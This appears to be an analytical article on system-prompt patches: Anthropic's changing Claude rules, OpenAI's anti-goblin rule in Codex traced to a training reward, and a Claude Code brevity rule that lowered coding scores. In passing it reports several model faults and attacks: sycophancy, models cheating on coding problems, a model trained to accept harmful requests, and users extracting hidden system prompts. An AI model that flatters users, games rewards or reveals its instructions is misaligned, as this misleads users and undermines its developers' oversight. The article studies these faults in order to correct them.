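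While removing old fixes from Claude 4's prompt, Anthropic added a rule against opening a reply by calling a question or idea "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent", or anything similar. Breunig linked this rule to the GPT-4o sycophancy episode a month earlier, which came too late for Anthropic to train against the same fault. The timing fits, but Anthropic had already banned "Great!" as an opening in 2024, so it may have been correcting an existing tendency in Claude. The Sonnet 4.6 prompt of February 2026 no longer included the Claude 4 rule.

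Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compared system prompts to warning signs, which usually mean that somebody once did something stupid. He suggested reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do. This works well for the ban on "Certainly" but less well for rules that respond to a news event or a legal risk.

### Rules that came back

The prompts from 2026 show how uneven the cycle can be. The table below compares five dated texts. The first two come from Anthropic's archive when it was still a single page. The third comes from Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of the Claude Fable 5 page, and the last two from Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian edition. The prompts themselves are in English.

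| Rule | Sonnet 4.6, Feb. 17 | Opus 4.7, Apr. 16 | Fable 5, June 9 | Opus 5, July 24 | Opus 5, Nov. 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No bullet points in reports and explanations unless asked | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Don't encourage reliance on Claude | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Avoid echoing distress in ways that amplify it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
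| Notice about export controls | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Procedure for children's medicine doses | No | No | No | No | Yes |

When Anthropic dropped the ban on "genuinely" and "honestly" from the Opus 4.7 prompt, Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused these words. He may have been right about that model, and Fable 5 also launched without the ban. By July, Anthropic had restored the ban for Opus 5, explaining that such words "come off as disingenuous".

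The ban was also in the prompt for Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1 according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compared that prompt with the Fable 5 prompt, which lacked the ban. He called the ban a good example of a hotfix and guessed that the habit was hard to train out or that someone had reported it too late. But Anthropic had already been using the same ban in February, so the habit was at least seven months old. Either training had never fully removed it, or training for the later models had brought it back. A team that deletes a patch should therefore keep the test that justified it and run that test on every new model.

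Anthropic's November prompt for Opus 5 bans the word "genuinely" but also uses it, in an instruction to give no verdict on what is "genuinely contested". Nobody seems to have measured whether the word's presence in that instruction makes the model more likely to use it.

Anthropic restored two instructions about users in distress to Opus 5's prompt without changing the model. In April, it had instructed Opus 4.7 to avoid reflective listening that reinforces negative feelings, and to avoid safety assessment questions when a user seems to be in crisis. The first Opus 5 prompt omitted both instructions, but they were back by October 30. Anthropic may have expected Opus 5 not to need the instructions and then found that it did. The archive doesn't include the reasons for these changes, but the reversal shows that deleting an instruction isn't proof that training had solved the problem.

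Anthropic might also delete a rule because it disliked the rule's effects. A passage in the Fable 5 prompt told Claude not to foster reliance on itself, and never to thank people merely for reaching out or ask them to keep talking. Anthropic removed the passage for Fable 5.1. Breunig wanted to see the data behind this decision. He thought that at best the passage had made conversations end abruptly, and at worst it had reduced how much people used the product. There is no evidence yet for either explanation. The Opus 5 prompt still includes a separate instruction to respect a user's wish to end a conversation.

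### What the rules of late 2026 are for

The prompts Anthropic published between September and November 2026 contain patches with several purposes, and a patch's purpose affects how long it is likely to last.

The most familiar use of temporary rules is to correct a model's word habits. On October 30, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 5 prompt telling Claude to write "the way a knowledgeable person would talk". It listed habits to avoid, including asides between dashes, sentences that set up a reveal with a colon, and stock phrases such as "worth noting". Like the ban on "Certainly", these rules are patches that better training could make unnecessary. They also have the weakness Askell noticed in 2024, that a model that gives up one mannerism may pick up another.

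Other lines supply facts that the model could not have learned in training. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Three days later it suspended access to both to comply with US export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May, so Anthropic put these dates in its prompt and told it to confirm the suspension if asked. Willison read the notice as a way to prevent wrong answers, which fits its wording. Anthropic wrote that Claude "knows about them only from this notice" and should search for newer information when it can.

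A notice like this can stop a model from denying a real event, as Claude had denied Trump's presidency. It needs no new training, and it should become unnecessary once a model's training data covers the event. Until then, somebody has to keep it up to date.

The song lyrics rule probably has a legal purpose. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic forbade Claude to reproduce lyrics, poems or passages from books, even in part. The rule also covers melodies written out note by note and lines that a user pastes in one at a time while describing the song as their own. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date, not the user's word. After declining a request, Claude must also decline narrower versions of it for the rest of the conversation.

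Anthropic added this section within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing it for training on databases of lyrics. Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence, and a link is plausible, though Anthropic has not stated its motive. The link is less certain because a prompt rule can't change what Anthropic trained on, only how often Claude reproduces lyrics, and because the published Opus 5 prompt still lacked the section in November. A company worried about lyrics would presumably want the rule in every model, but Anthropic may have put it in an unpublished part of that prompt or relied on other controls.

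The copyright rules also had a side effect. Anthropic included an example to show how Claude should decline to draw a famous character. In it, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude recognizes Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the same request, Fable 5.1 returned the sample reply almost word for word, including the axolotl. He wondered whether the model would now mention axolotls slightly more often in other conversations. An example makes a rule easier to follow, but the model may also copy the example itself.

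Safety rules have the clearest official explanation. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and needed improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic had "largely dealt with" these problems by updating the Claude.ai system prompt, and was working on them in training for future models. The company thus confirmed the sequence Askell described for "Certainly", a prompt fix followed by a training fix, but for a far more serious fault and with the training fix still unfinished.

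The Fable 5 prompt from the same day fits this account. It has detailed instructions for these conversations. For example, when someone describes a bad experience with a crisis service, Claude should acknowledge it without suggesting that all future help will go the same way. In September, Anthropic added another rule for Fable 5.1 that Claude must never tell people that self-harm works or helps, even when they say so themselves. Breunig assumed that Anthropic was training against this too, but thought it was hard to get right because the model also learns to affirm what users tell it.

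The new line suggests that prompt rules were still needed after three months of further work, though Anthropic may never have intended to remove them all. In December 2025 Anthropic described the system prompt and training as the two ways it shapes Claude's behavior in these situations. Keeping a rule with a small measured benefit may be reasonable if a single bad reply can do serious harm.

By October 30, Anthropic had added a rule about children's medicine to the Opus 5 prompt. It applies only when someone who isn't a health professional at work says that an over-the-counter medicine is for a child. If the person gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude asks for both. It then looks up the product's label on the web and checks it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it must not give a number from memory. Anthropic explains in the prompt that a small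 error can harm an infant or toddler, but doesn't say whether a particular incident led to the rule.

Better training might improve Claude's recall of doses, but labels change and products differ, so checking the label would still be safer. This patch is likely to stay in the prompt longer than the ones about word choice. It depends on the web search tool, which users can turn off.

### The rule against bullet points

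For much of 2026, Anthropic used the system prompt to stop Claude from overusing bullet points. The Fable 5 version required prose, with no bullets or numbered lists "anywhere", in reports, technical documents and explanations unless the user asked for a list. It allowed formatting elsewhere only when the user requested it or the material couldn't be made clear without it.

Breunig argued that this produced a new fault. He called Fable 5 and Opus 5 "terrible writers" that wrote bulleted lists without the bullets, packing curt points into dense paragraphs. He blamed this partly on a prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why. A model could comply by deleting the symbols and leaving the points unchanged, which would make the text harder to read than the list.

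Anthropic loosened the formatting rules with Fable 5.1. Its prompt permits lists when they "help with clarity" but keeps them out of friendly, personal or emotional chats, on the grounds that formatting makes a conversation feel more formal. The prompt retains one older rule, that Claude doesn't use bullets when declining a request, to "soften the blow".

Breunig's argument is plausible for Fable 5 but harder to extend to Opus 5, whose first published prompt, dated July 24, already had the looser rule. If Opus 5 still wrote cramped prose, a strict ban on bullets in that prompt can't have been the cause. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also complicate the argument, because they had the strict rule but Breunig did not include them in his complaint.

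Training probably contributed. Anthropic's system card described the written reasoning of Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, as denser and fuller of jargon than that of earlier models. That description is of reasoning, not finished answers, but it matches the complaint. In October, three months after Opus 5 got the looser bullet rule, Anthropic was still asking that model for short, direct sentences instead of "compressed or clever phrasing". Having readers compare Fable 5's prose with and without the bullet rule would show how much the rule mattered, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

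### How long the prompts have become

The Claude 3 prompt of March 2024 was eight short paragraphs. By the spring of 2025, the full Claude 3.7 prompt that Johnson extracted was 16,739 words. Breunig compared it with the 2,218-word prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT. Nearly 80% of the Claude text was about tools such as web search and Google Drive. The Claude 4 prompt was about 23,000 tokens, more than 11% of the model's context window.

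Later extractions are larger still. *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier*, a post on a developer forum, gives about 120 kilobytes for Fable 5, compared with 110 for Claude 3.7. Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak* reports a file of 269 kilobytes. These figures come from users who got the model to print its instructions, and the length depends on which features were on at the time, so they don't prove that the prompt more than doubled between June and September.

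Fable 5's published core prompt had roughly 22,000 characters in June. Opus 5's grew from about 21,700 characters in July to 26,400 on October 30 and 27,300 on November 9, an increase of about a quarter in less than four months. Most of the additions concerned children's medicine, writing style, people in distress and questions about politicians.

In the October version, Anthropic told Claude not to answer a voting question by pointing users to the party or candidate associated with their personal characteristics. Ten days later, it added a paragraph that lets Claude name candidates who fit the views a user has shared, though Claude must still refuse to fill out a ballot. Clarifications like this tend to make the prompt longer.

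Outdated wording can also stay in a prompt by oversight, even when someone edits the passage containing it. Some requests to Fable go to Opus 5 instead when they trigger a safety filter, and the July prompt included the remark that users might be confused because this arrangement was "very recent!" In November, three and a half months later, Anthropic added Fable 5.2 to the passage's list of affected models but left the remark in place, a harmless mistake.

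Anthropic also shortens prompts. Between April and June 2026, it rewrote many passages in fewer words. For Fable 5.1, it replaced guidelines suggesting one web search for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research with an instruction to use as many as needed "and no more". Breunig suspected that newer models had followed the old numbers too literally. Anthropic cut far more from Claude Code's prompt, where Shihipar found that examples "tend to constrain" the new models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*.

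The November 9 prompt for Opus 5 was the first version to list Fable 5.2 as available. It still had the ban on "genuinely", the advice on plain writing, the export-control notice and the rules on medicine and self-harm. Fable 5.2 has its own prompt.

### What the archive leaves out

The archive leaves out the prompts for Claude Code and for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. It also omits the tool descriptions that Claude receives in its apps. In April 2026, Willison asked Claude to list its tools, and it listed 23, including web search and a recipe display. If the published share of the prompt is still what it was for Claude 3.7, most of the text the model receives is unpublished.

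That makes deletions harder to interpret. The Fable 5 prompt included a rule for ending a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. Fable 5.1's published prompt omits the rule, but when Willison asked the model about it, the model described a more cautious version, with several attempts to redirect the conversation before a warning. Anthropic had apparently rewritten the rule and moved it to an unpublished block of instructions, so comparing only the published prompts would wrongly suggest that Anthropic had dropped it. Some of the other lines that disappeared from the archive may have moved too.

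Anthropic also publishes the text of a change without the measurements behind it. The archive shows when a rule was in the published prompt, and the wording sometimes includes a reason. Outsiders depend on statements like Askell's, a sentence in a system card, or their own tests to learn whether the rule worked or whether a later model still needed it.

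## Codex, 2026: a prompt rule against goblins

In April 2026, OpenAI's instructions for its coding agent, Codex, included a rule against talking about goblins. OpenAI explained the rule within days of releasing the model it was written for, whereas Anthropic's archive rarely explains why a line is there. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit of mentioning goblins to a reward used in training and gave figures for how the habit spread. OpenAI had already begun training its next model, GPT-5.5, when it found the cause, so it added the rule to that model's prompt.

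### How the habit entered the weights

ChatGPT users can choose a personality, which adds instructions to the system prompt. Until March 2026, one of the choices was "Nerdy". Its prompt described a "playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also trained its models to write in the Nerdy style, using a reward that gave higher scores to replies that did so.

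The first clear sign of trouble came after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed. It didn't publish the rates these increases started from, so both words may still have been rare.

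With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and this time OpenAI compared the personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". All the other responses, 97.5% of the total, accounted for the remaining 33.3%. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the two mention rates relative to the average, and their ratio is

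(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. This alone doesn't show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy prompt included an instruction to use playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may bring up fantasy games more often than other users.

Better evidence came from the training records. With help from Codex, OpenAI took replies that the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward scored the replies with those words higher. This figure doesn't show how strong the preference was, or whether the words themselves caused it, since a reply with a goblin in it was probably more playful in other ways too. Either way, training would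 encourage the words, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring reply more likely, including the parts that didn't earn the score.

OpenAI had seen a much more extreme case years earlier. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's team there accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, so the model learned to steer its text toward a wedding whatever the prompt. The goblins were harder to notice because they appeared gradually, without the falling test score that usually reveals a fault.

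### How it spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned the creatures without it. During training, the company tracked how often the model mentioned them with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

A habit can spread to every personality and still seem limited to Nerdy. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the model mentions goblins in 780 of every 100,000 Nerdy replies and 10 of every 100,000 others. If training triples both rates, they become 2,340 and 30. The ratio is still 78, so a chart of mentions by personality shows the same proportions, even though users who never chose Nerdy see three times as many mentions of goblins.

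Both kinds of reply come from the same weights θ, so training that makes creatures more common in one can easily make them more common in the other. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own writing made this worse. Replies that mentioned creatures earned high rewards, so the model wrote more of them, and some of its replies then became example answers for further training. A search of the example answers for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI didn't publish how many of these examples came from Nerdy training, so this loop is a likely but unmeasured explanation.

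The case led other researchers to ask when a habit learned under one prompt stays there. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained two small open models on four habits, one of which was putting the word "goblin" in answers to all kinds of questions. They trained a separate copy for each combination of model, habit and 15 system prompts, 120 copies in all. For each copy they then calculated

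narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Before training, they had measured how far each prompt shifted the model's internal activity compared with having no system prompt. The larger the shift, the narrower the habit tended to stay, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. They propose that a model has a default character underlying all the roles it plays. On this account, training under a bland prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" changes that shared character, so the habit appears everywhere, while training under a more distinctive prompt mostly changes one role.

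This doesn't quite fit the simplest version of OpenAI's account, in which rewarding goblins under the Nerdy prompt was enough to spread them. One test prompt, "Playful Mentor", sounds a lot like Nerdy, yet a model that learned to mention goblins under it mentioned them mostly under that prompt. The rate was 62 percentage points higher there than under other prompts.

But another experiment fits the feedback loop well. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then continued the same training under a distinctive one. Averaged over three prompts, the gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8, and the second round of training strengthened the habit about equally everywhere. If creature-filled replies had already entered OpenAI's general training data, the effect of later Nerdy rewards could have spread similarly. The comparison is only suggestive, because these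 were small models that learned the habit from examples, whereas OpenAI's models first learned it from rewards.

### The rule in the Codex instructions

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, after launching GPT-5.4. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned as often as everyone else did, total mentions should have dropped by about two thirds. OpenAI did record a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy replies from the comparison.

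When OpenAI began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, employees immediately noticed its habit of using goblins as a figure of speech. Going back to GPT-5.4 would not have helped, because it had the habit too, as did every model since GPT-5.1 to a lesser degree. OpenAI added a sentence to the system prompt, which took much less time than repeating part of the training would have.

The instructions for the command-line version of Codex are public, and Willison (2026) quoted the rule on April 28. It begins, "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", and makes an exception only where a creature is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI had identified mentions of the six named creatures as tics. The phrase "other animals or creatures" is probably meant to stop the model from switching to different ones, much as Askell's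 list for Claude guarded against other affirmations.

Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* pointed out that the rule appears twice in identical words. The first copy follows an instruction about the tone of the final answer, and the second follows a ban on platitudes in which the model says it will do a good thing instead of an obviously bad one. OpenAI didn't explain the repetition. It may have wanted the rule to cover both final answers and the progress reports an agent writes while it works, and it may also have found that one copy wasn't enough.

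Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) includes a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. Mollick noted that system prompts are usually as short as possible, so he assumed that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. Others suspected a publicity stunt, but Nick Pash, who works on Codex, denied it.

The habit also appeared outside Codex. Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched his chat logs with agents that ran on GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a separate agent program, and found that one had used "goblin" several times in a day. To Gizmodo, the word looked like a substitute for "thingy". Pash replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the rule. OpenClaw presumably sent the model its own instructions, without OpenAI's ban, so users like Roth still saw the habit.

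OpenAI gave no figures for how well the rule worked in Codex. Zhao and colleagues tested an instruction against a trained tendency in a harder case. They trained a small model to accept harmful requests, and without a system prompt it accepted all of them. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, it accepted 26.2%. Before that training, the same model had accepted none, with or without the prompt. Avoiding the word "goblin" is a much simpler task than recognizing a harmful request, so the Codex rule may well have worked better than that prompt did.

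### A patch that users can remove

OpenAI ended its explanation with a command for people who wanted to "let the creatures run free". The command reads the GPT-5.5 instructions that Codex keeps on the user's computer, removes every line containing the word "goblins", saves the rest as a new file, and starts Codex with that file instead of the original. The rule appears twice, each time on its own line, so the command removes both copies and leaves the other instructions unchanged.

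OpenAI's offer of a command that removes the rule suggests that it expected the goblins to return once the rule was gone, which means the tendency was still in GPT-5.5's weights and the prompt was suppressing it. Anyone could also use the command to measure how much the rule helped, by comparing outputs with and without the rule.

Users could remove the rule because the Codex program runs on their own machines and accepts a replacement for its base instructions. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers add the system prompt, so users can't delete it, although they can argue against it in their messages. Making the patch optional is harmless for a verbal tic, and even friendly to users. A developer could not safely handle a dangerous behavior this way, because the people most interested in that behavior would be the first to remove the rule.

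### The patch and the lasting fix

To curb the habit, OpenAI also retired the personality, removed the reward that favored creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words.

| Measure | What it changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | A prompt that drew out the habit | The habit in existing weights, at a lower rate under other prompts |
| Adding the rule to Codex | GPT-5.5's replies in Codex | The habit in GPT-5.5's weights, and in products without the rule |
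| Removing the reward | The training of later models | Models already trained |
| Filtering the data | The examples later models learn from | Models already trained, and any tics nobody had spotted |

Retiring the personality only removed a system prompt and left the weights unchanged, so it was more like the Codex rule than the two changes to training. Users lost a style that some of them had chosen.

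Even with the reward removed, a new model could learn to mention goblins from examples that older models had written, so the filter was also needed. The filter alone was not enough, because reinforcement learning could teach the habit again if the reward remained. Both measures came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training was already under way.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest another option, which is to train a model to keep a habit under one system prompt without spreading it to others. They added a training penalty for changes in the model's replies without a system prompt. In one model that had learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the word appeared in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. With the penalty, the figures were 61% and 4.5%. A developer who wanted a playful personality that mentions goblins and a coding agent that doesn't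 might try this. But when they tested the penalty in reinforcement learning, where the unwanted behavior was cheating on coding problems, it nearly eliminated the cheating even under the training prompt. The penalty might also prevent a model from learning a Nerdy style that training rewards.

### GPT-5.6 and later models

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026), reported that an OpenAI researcher had said the problem was fixed in the new model, which would now mention goblins in moderation, when the moment was cute or suitable. The timing is consistent with the fix coming from the training changes. The behavior the researcher described is looser than the Codex rule, which did not allow goblins just because the moment was cute. Like Askell's outright ban on "Sure", the rule seems to have been stricter than what its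 developer wanted.

The announcement didn't include figures for how often the model mentioned creatures, so it's hard to say how complete the fix was. It's also unclear from the announcement whether the rule remained in the prompt. OpenAI revised the Codex instructions for GPT-5.6 after the model's release, and sayan-oai's *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144* copied the new text into the stable version of the program, which still contained the old text. The summary of that change doesn't mention creatures, but the change shows that a prompt edit can reach users of an installed program late, unlike an edit on a company's own servers.

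OpenAI does not appear to have published a goblin count for the models from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, or to have said that it dropped the rule for them. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their instructions and avoid bloated context, but this applies to text that developers write themselves. If Codex still stores its base instructions in the same place, a user could check for the rule by putting a newer model's name into OpenAI's command and searching the result for "goblins". Finding the rule would not prove that the model still needs it, because an instruction can remain in a prompt after the fault it addressed is gone.

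## Claude Code, 2026: a brevity rule that lowered coding scores

OpenAI reported no side effects from the goblin rule in Codex, which targeted a verbal habit. In April 2026 Anthropic added a rule against wordiness to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, and the agent got worse at coding. Anthropic removed the rule four days later. Its April 23 account of that spring's quality complaints included the rule's exact wording and the measured drop in coding scores, details that developers rarely give.

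### The rule and the tests it passed

Claude Code works in steps. The model writes some text, makes a tool call (a request to read a file or run a command), receives the result and continues until the task is finished. It then writes a final response to the user. Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write a lot, and said this made the model smarter on hard problems but used more output tokens.

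A few weeks before the model's release, Anthropic started adjusting Claude Code for it. One addition to the prompt, headed "Length limits", told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". As written, the exception covers only the final response, so the model had no explicit permission to exceed 25 words between tool calls, even to explain a complicated bug.

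Claude Code had used length rules before. In September 2025, Anthropic softened one from "You MUST answer concisely with fewer than 4 lines" to a remark that a concise response is generally that short (*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*). The numeric limits also existed before April 16. On March 31, Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source by including a debugging file in an update (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), a blog post based on the exposed code, reports that the public prompt said "Be extra concise", while the version for Anthropic's employees already had the 25-word and 100-word limits.

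The limits seem to have reduced output only slightly. *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis*, another blog post on the leak, puts the reduction in output tokens at about 1.2%. It also suggests that readers add similar limits to their own instruction files. Anyone who did so would still have had those limits after Anthropic removed its own.

Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* describes the model as less verbose by default than Opus 4.6, with shorter answers to simple questions and longer ones to open-ended requests. But Anthropic warned in its launch post that the model thinks more at higher effort levels, especially late in long agent sessions, and so produces more output. Both descriptions can be right if the extra text came mainly in long, difficult tasks. In that case, the brevity rule would have cut text mostly where Anthropic thought it was useful.

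### How Anthropic found the drop

Anthropic released the brevity rule alongside Opus 4.7 on April 16, after several weeks of internal testing found no regressions on the evaluations it ran. As part of its ongoing investigation into older complaints about Claude Code, the company then removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the rule in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the rule in the April 20 release.

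Anthropic didn't name the evaluation or say whether the 3% drop was in percentage points or relative to the original score. Suppose the evaluation has 500 tasks and the agent solves 300 of them, or 60%, without the brevity rule. A drop of three percentage points would take it to 57%, or 15 fewer tasks. A relative drop of 3% would take it to 58.2%, or nine fewer. Chance could more easily produce either drop if there were few tasks and repeated runs, but Anthropic didn't publish those numbers.

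The drop appeared in two models, so it is less likely to be due to chance. But it came from one evaluation in a larger set, and Anthropic did not report the other results. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* called it a "3% quality drop", which makes a single test result sound like a measure of the whole product.

Anthropic wrote in its summary that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but in its detailed explanation it attributed the drop to this one line. Both accounts can be true if the lines interact. Suppose the agent solves 60% of tasks with neither of two new lines, 60% with either one alone and 57% with both. Removing either line brings the score back to 60%, so an ablation that removes one line at a time would attribute the full three-point drop to each. Anthropic did not identify the other changes, so nobody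 can assume that the same length rule would do the same damage in another prompt.

Interactions between instructions may also explain why the internal tests missed the problem. The leaked code shows that the employees' prompt, unlike the public one, also included instructions to point out users' misconceptions and nearby bugs, and to check that work ran before reporting it complete. For larger changes, a second agent had to try to break the result. These checks could have caught mistakes that the length limits caused, so the rule may have done less harm in staff testing than in public use. Anthropic has not confirmed this, but it promised afterward that more of its staff would use the exact public version.

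### Four days in six weeks of complaints

When Opus 4.7 came out, users had been complaining for weeks that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect, 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
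| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an hour's idle time | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Going by these dates, Anthropic had already corrected the first two faults when it released the length limits, although users who hadn't updated could still have had the bug. The limits therefore can't explain complaints from March, but they prolonged a series of problems that Anthropic was already struggling to understand. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the faults.

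The April 16 release made before-and-after comparisons even harder, because someone who tried Claude Code on April 15 and again on April 17 might have had both new weights and a new prompt the second time. People who stayed on Opus 4.6 had a better basis for comparison, but a difference of a few tasks in a hundred is hard to notice in everyday work.

Outsiders could show that Claude Code's behavior had changed, but they couldn't isolate the prompt's effect. InfoQ described an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first toward editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Lower effort, lost reasoning and length limits could each plausibly produce that pattern. Session logs can't separate these causes because they only record what the agent did under whatever settings it had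 that day. Isolating the prompt's effect requires an ablation, which changes the prompt while keeping the other settings fixed.

One Reddit user reported that instructions about verbosity were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic deleted the numeric limits and kept older, vaguer requests for brevity, since the user quoted the words "short and concise". The user wrote a script to counter five faults that they attributed to the prompt and to training. InfoQ took the script's reported success as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but this is weak evidence because the script addressed all five faults at once and only the user judged the results.

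### How a length limit could affect coding

Anthropic did not explain why the rule lowered the score. One hypothesis is that the text between tool calls serves as notes for later steps. A sentence about why one approach failed can keep the model from trying it again, but with only 25 words, the model may leave the reason out. The March bug gives this hypothesis some support, because Claude became forgetful and repetitive when the software deleted its earlier reasoning. But that reasoning is separate from the text the rule limited, so the model could still have worked things out in its reasoning, unless it shortened that too.

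Research on reasoning length offers indirect evidence. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a finding that a model needs some minimum number of tokens to solve each task. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.23% using an average of about 6,066 tokens per problem, but 53.48% with a budget of 1,024 tokens. A hard budget is much harsher than an instruction, though, because it can stop the model before it reaches an answer. In *SEER* (2025), most models wrote less when asked to reason concisely, but the reductions were generally small and varied from model to model.

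A second hypothesis is that following any extra rule interferes with the main task. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They collected problems that a model had solved, derived five rules from each successful answer (one each about length, keywords, style, method and structure), and gave the model the same problems again with those rules attached. Its original answers already satisfied the rules, so adding them should not have made the problems harder.

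Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 92.6% of the coding problems, the best coding result of the 21 models. When Qi and colleagues added only a length rule, the smaller models solved an average of 73.9% of the coding problems they had solved before.

These figures overstate the interference somewhat. Qi and colleagues kept only problems that the model had already solved, so a second attempt could not improve on the first. As a control, they also reworded the math problems to make them longer without adding rules. Six models solved 92.6% to 97.9% of the reworded problems, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% when the rules were attached. The rules therefore seem to have lowered each model's score by about 3 to 8 percentage points. That is close to the size of Anthropic's drop, but the tasks and models are too different for the match to mean much.

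The researchers also measured the models' attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The models gave more weight to the rules in failed answers than in successful ones, particularly toward the end. The rules may have distracted the models, or models that were already going wrong may have started giving the rules more weight, but the measurement can't distinguish between these explanations.

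Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found that formatting rules, such as a required ending phrase, similarly lowered scores. On multiple-choice questions, three models' accuracy fell by about 6 to 10 percentage points. Mittal suggested that one of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, was using its reasoning on the format instead of the problem. The largest drop, from 93% to 27% in arithmetic, is less convincing because the test compared single problems without a formatting rule to sets of three problems with a rule.

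The length limits may also have made Claude do less work, for example by skipping a check that it would then have to describe. Or the evaluation may have graded written answers, in which case a response could lose marks for leaving something out even if the code was just as good. No published test distinguishes these possibilities.

Brevity can also improve accuracy. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) told large models to answer mathematics problems in under 50 words and reading questions in under 10. Their accuracy rose by 26 percentage points, from about 40%. However, Hakim had selected the 115 problems because small models did better on them than large ones, which left the large models unusual room to improve. On reading comprehension, which requires connecting several sentences of a passage, the large models fell slightly further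 behind the small ones under the limit. Work on a large codebase also requires connecting information from many places, so it may resemble the reading task more than the mathematics.

### Anthropic's new controls on prompt changes

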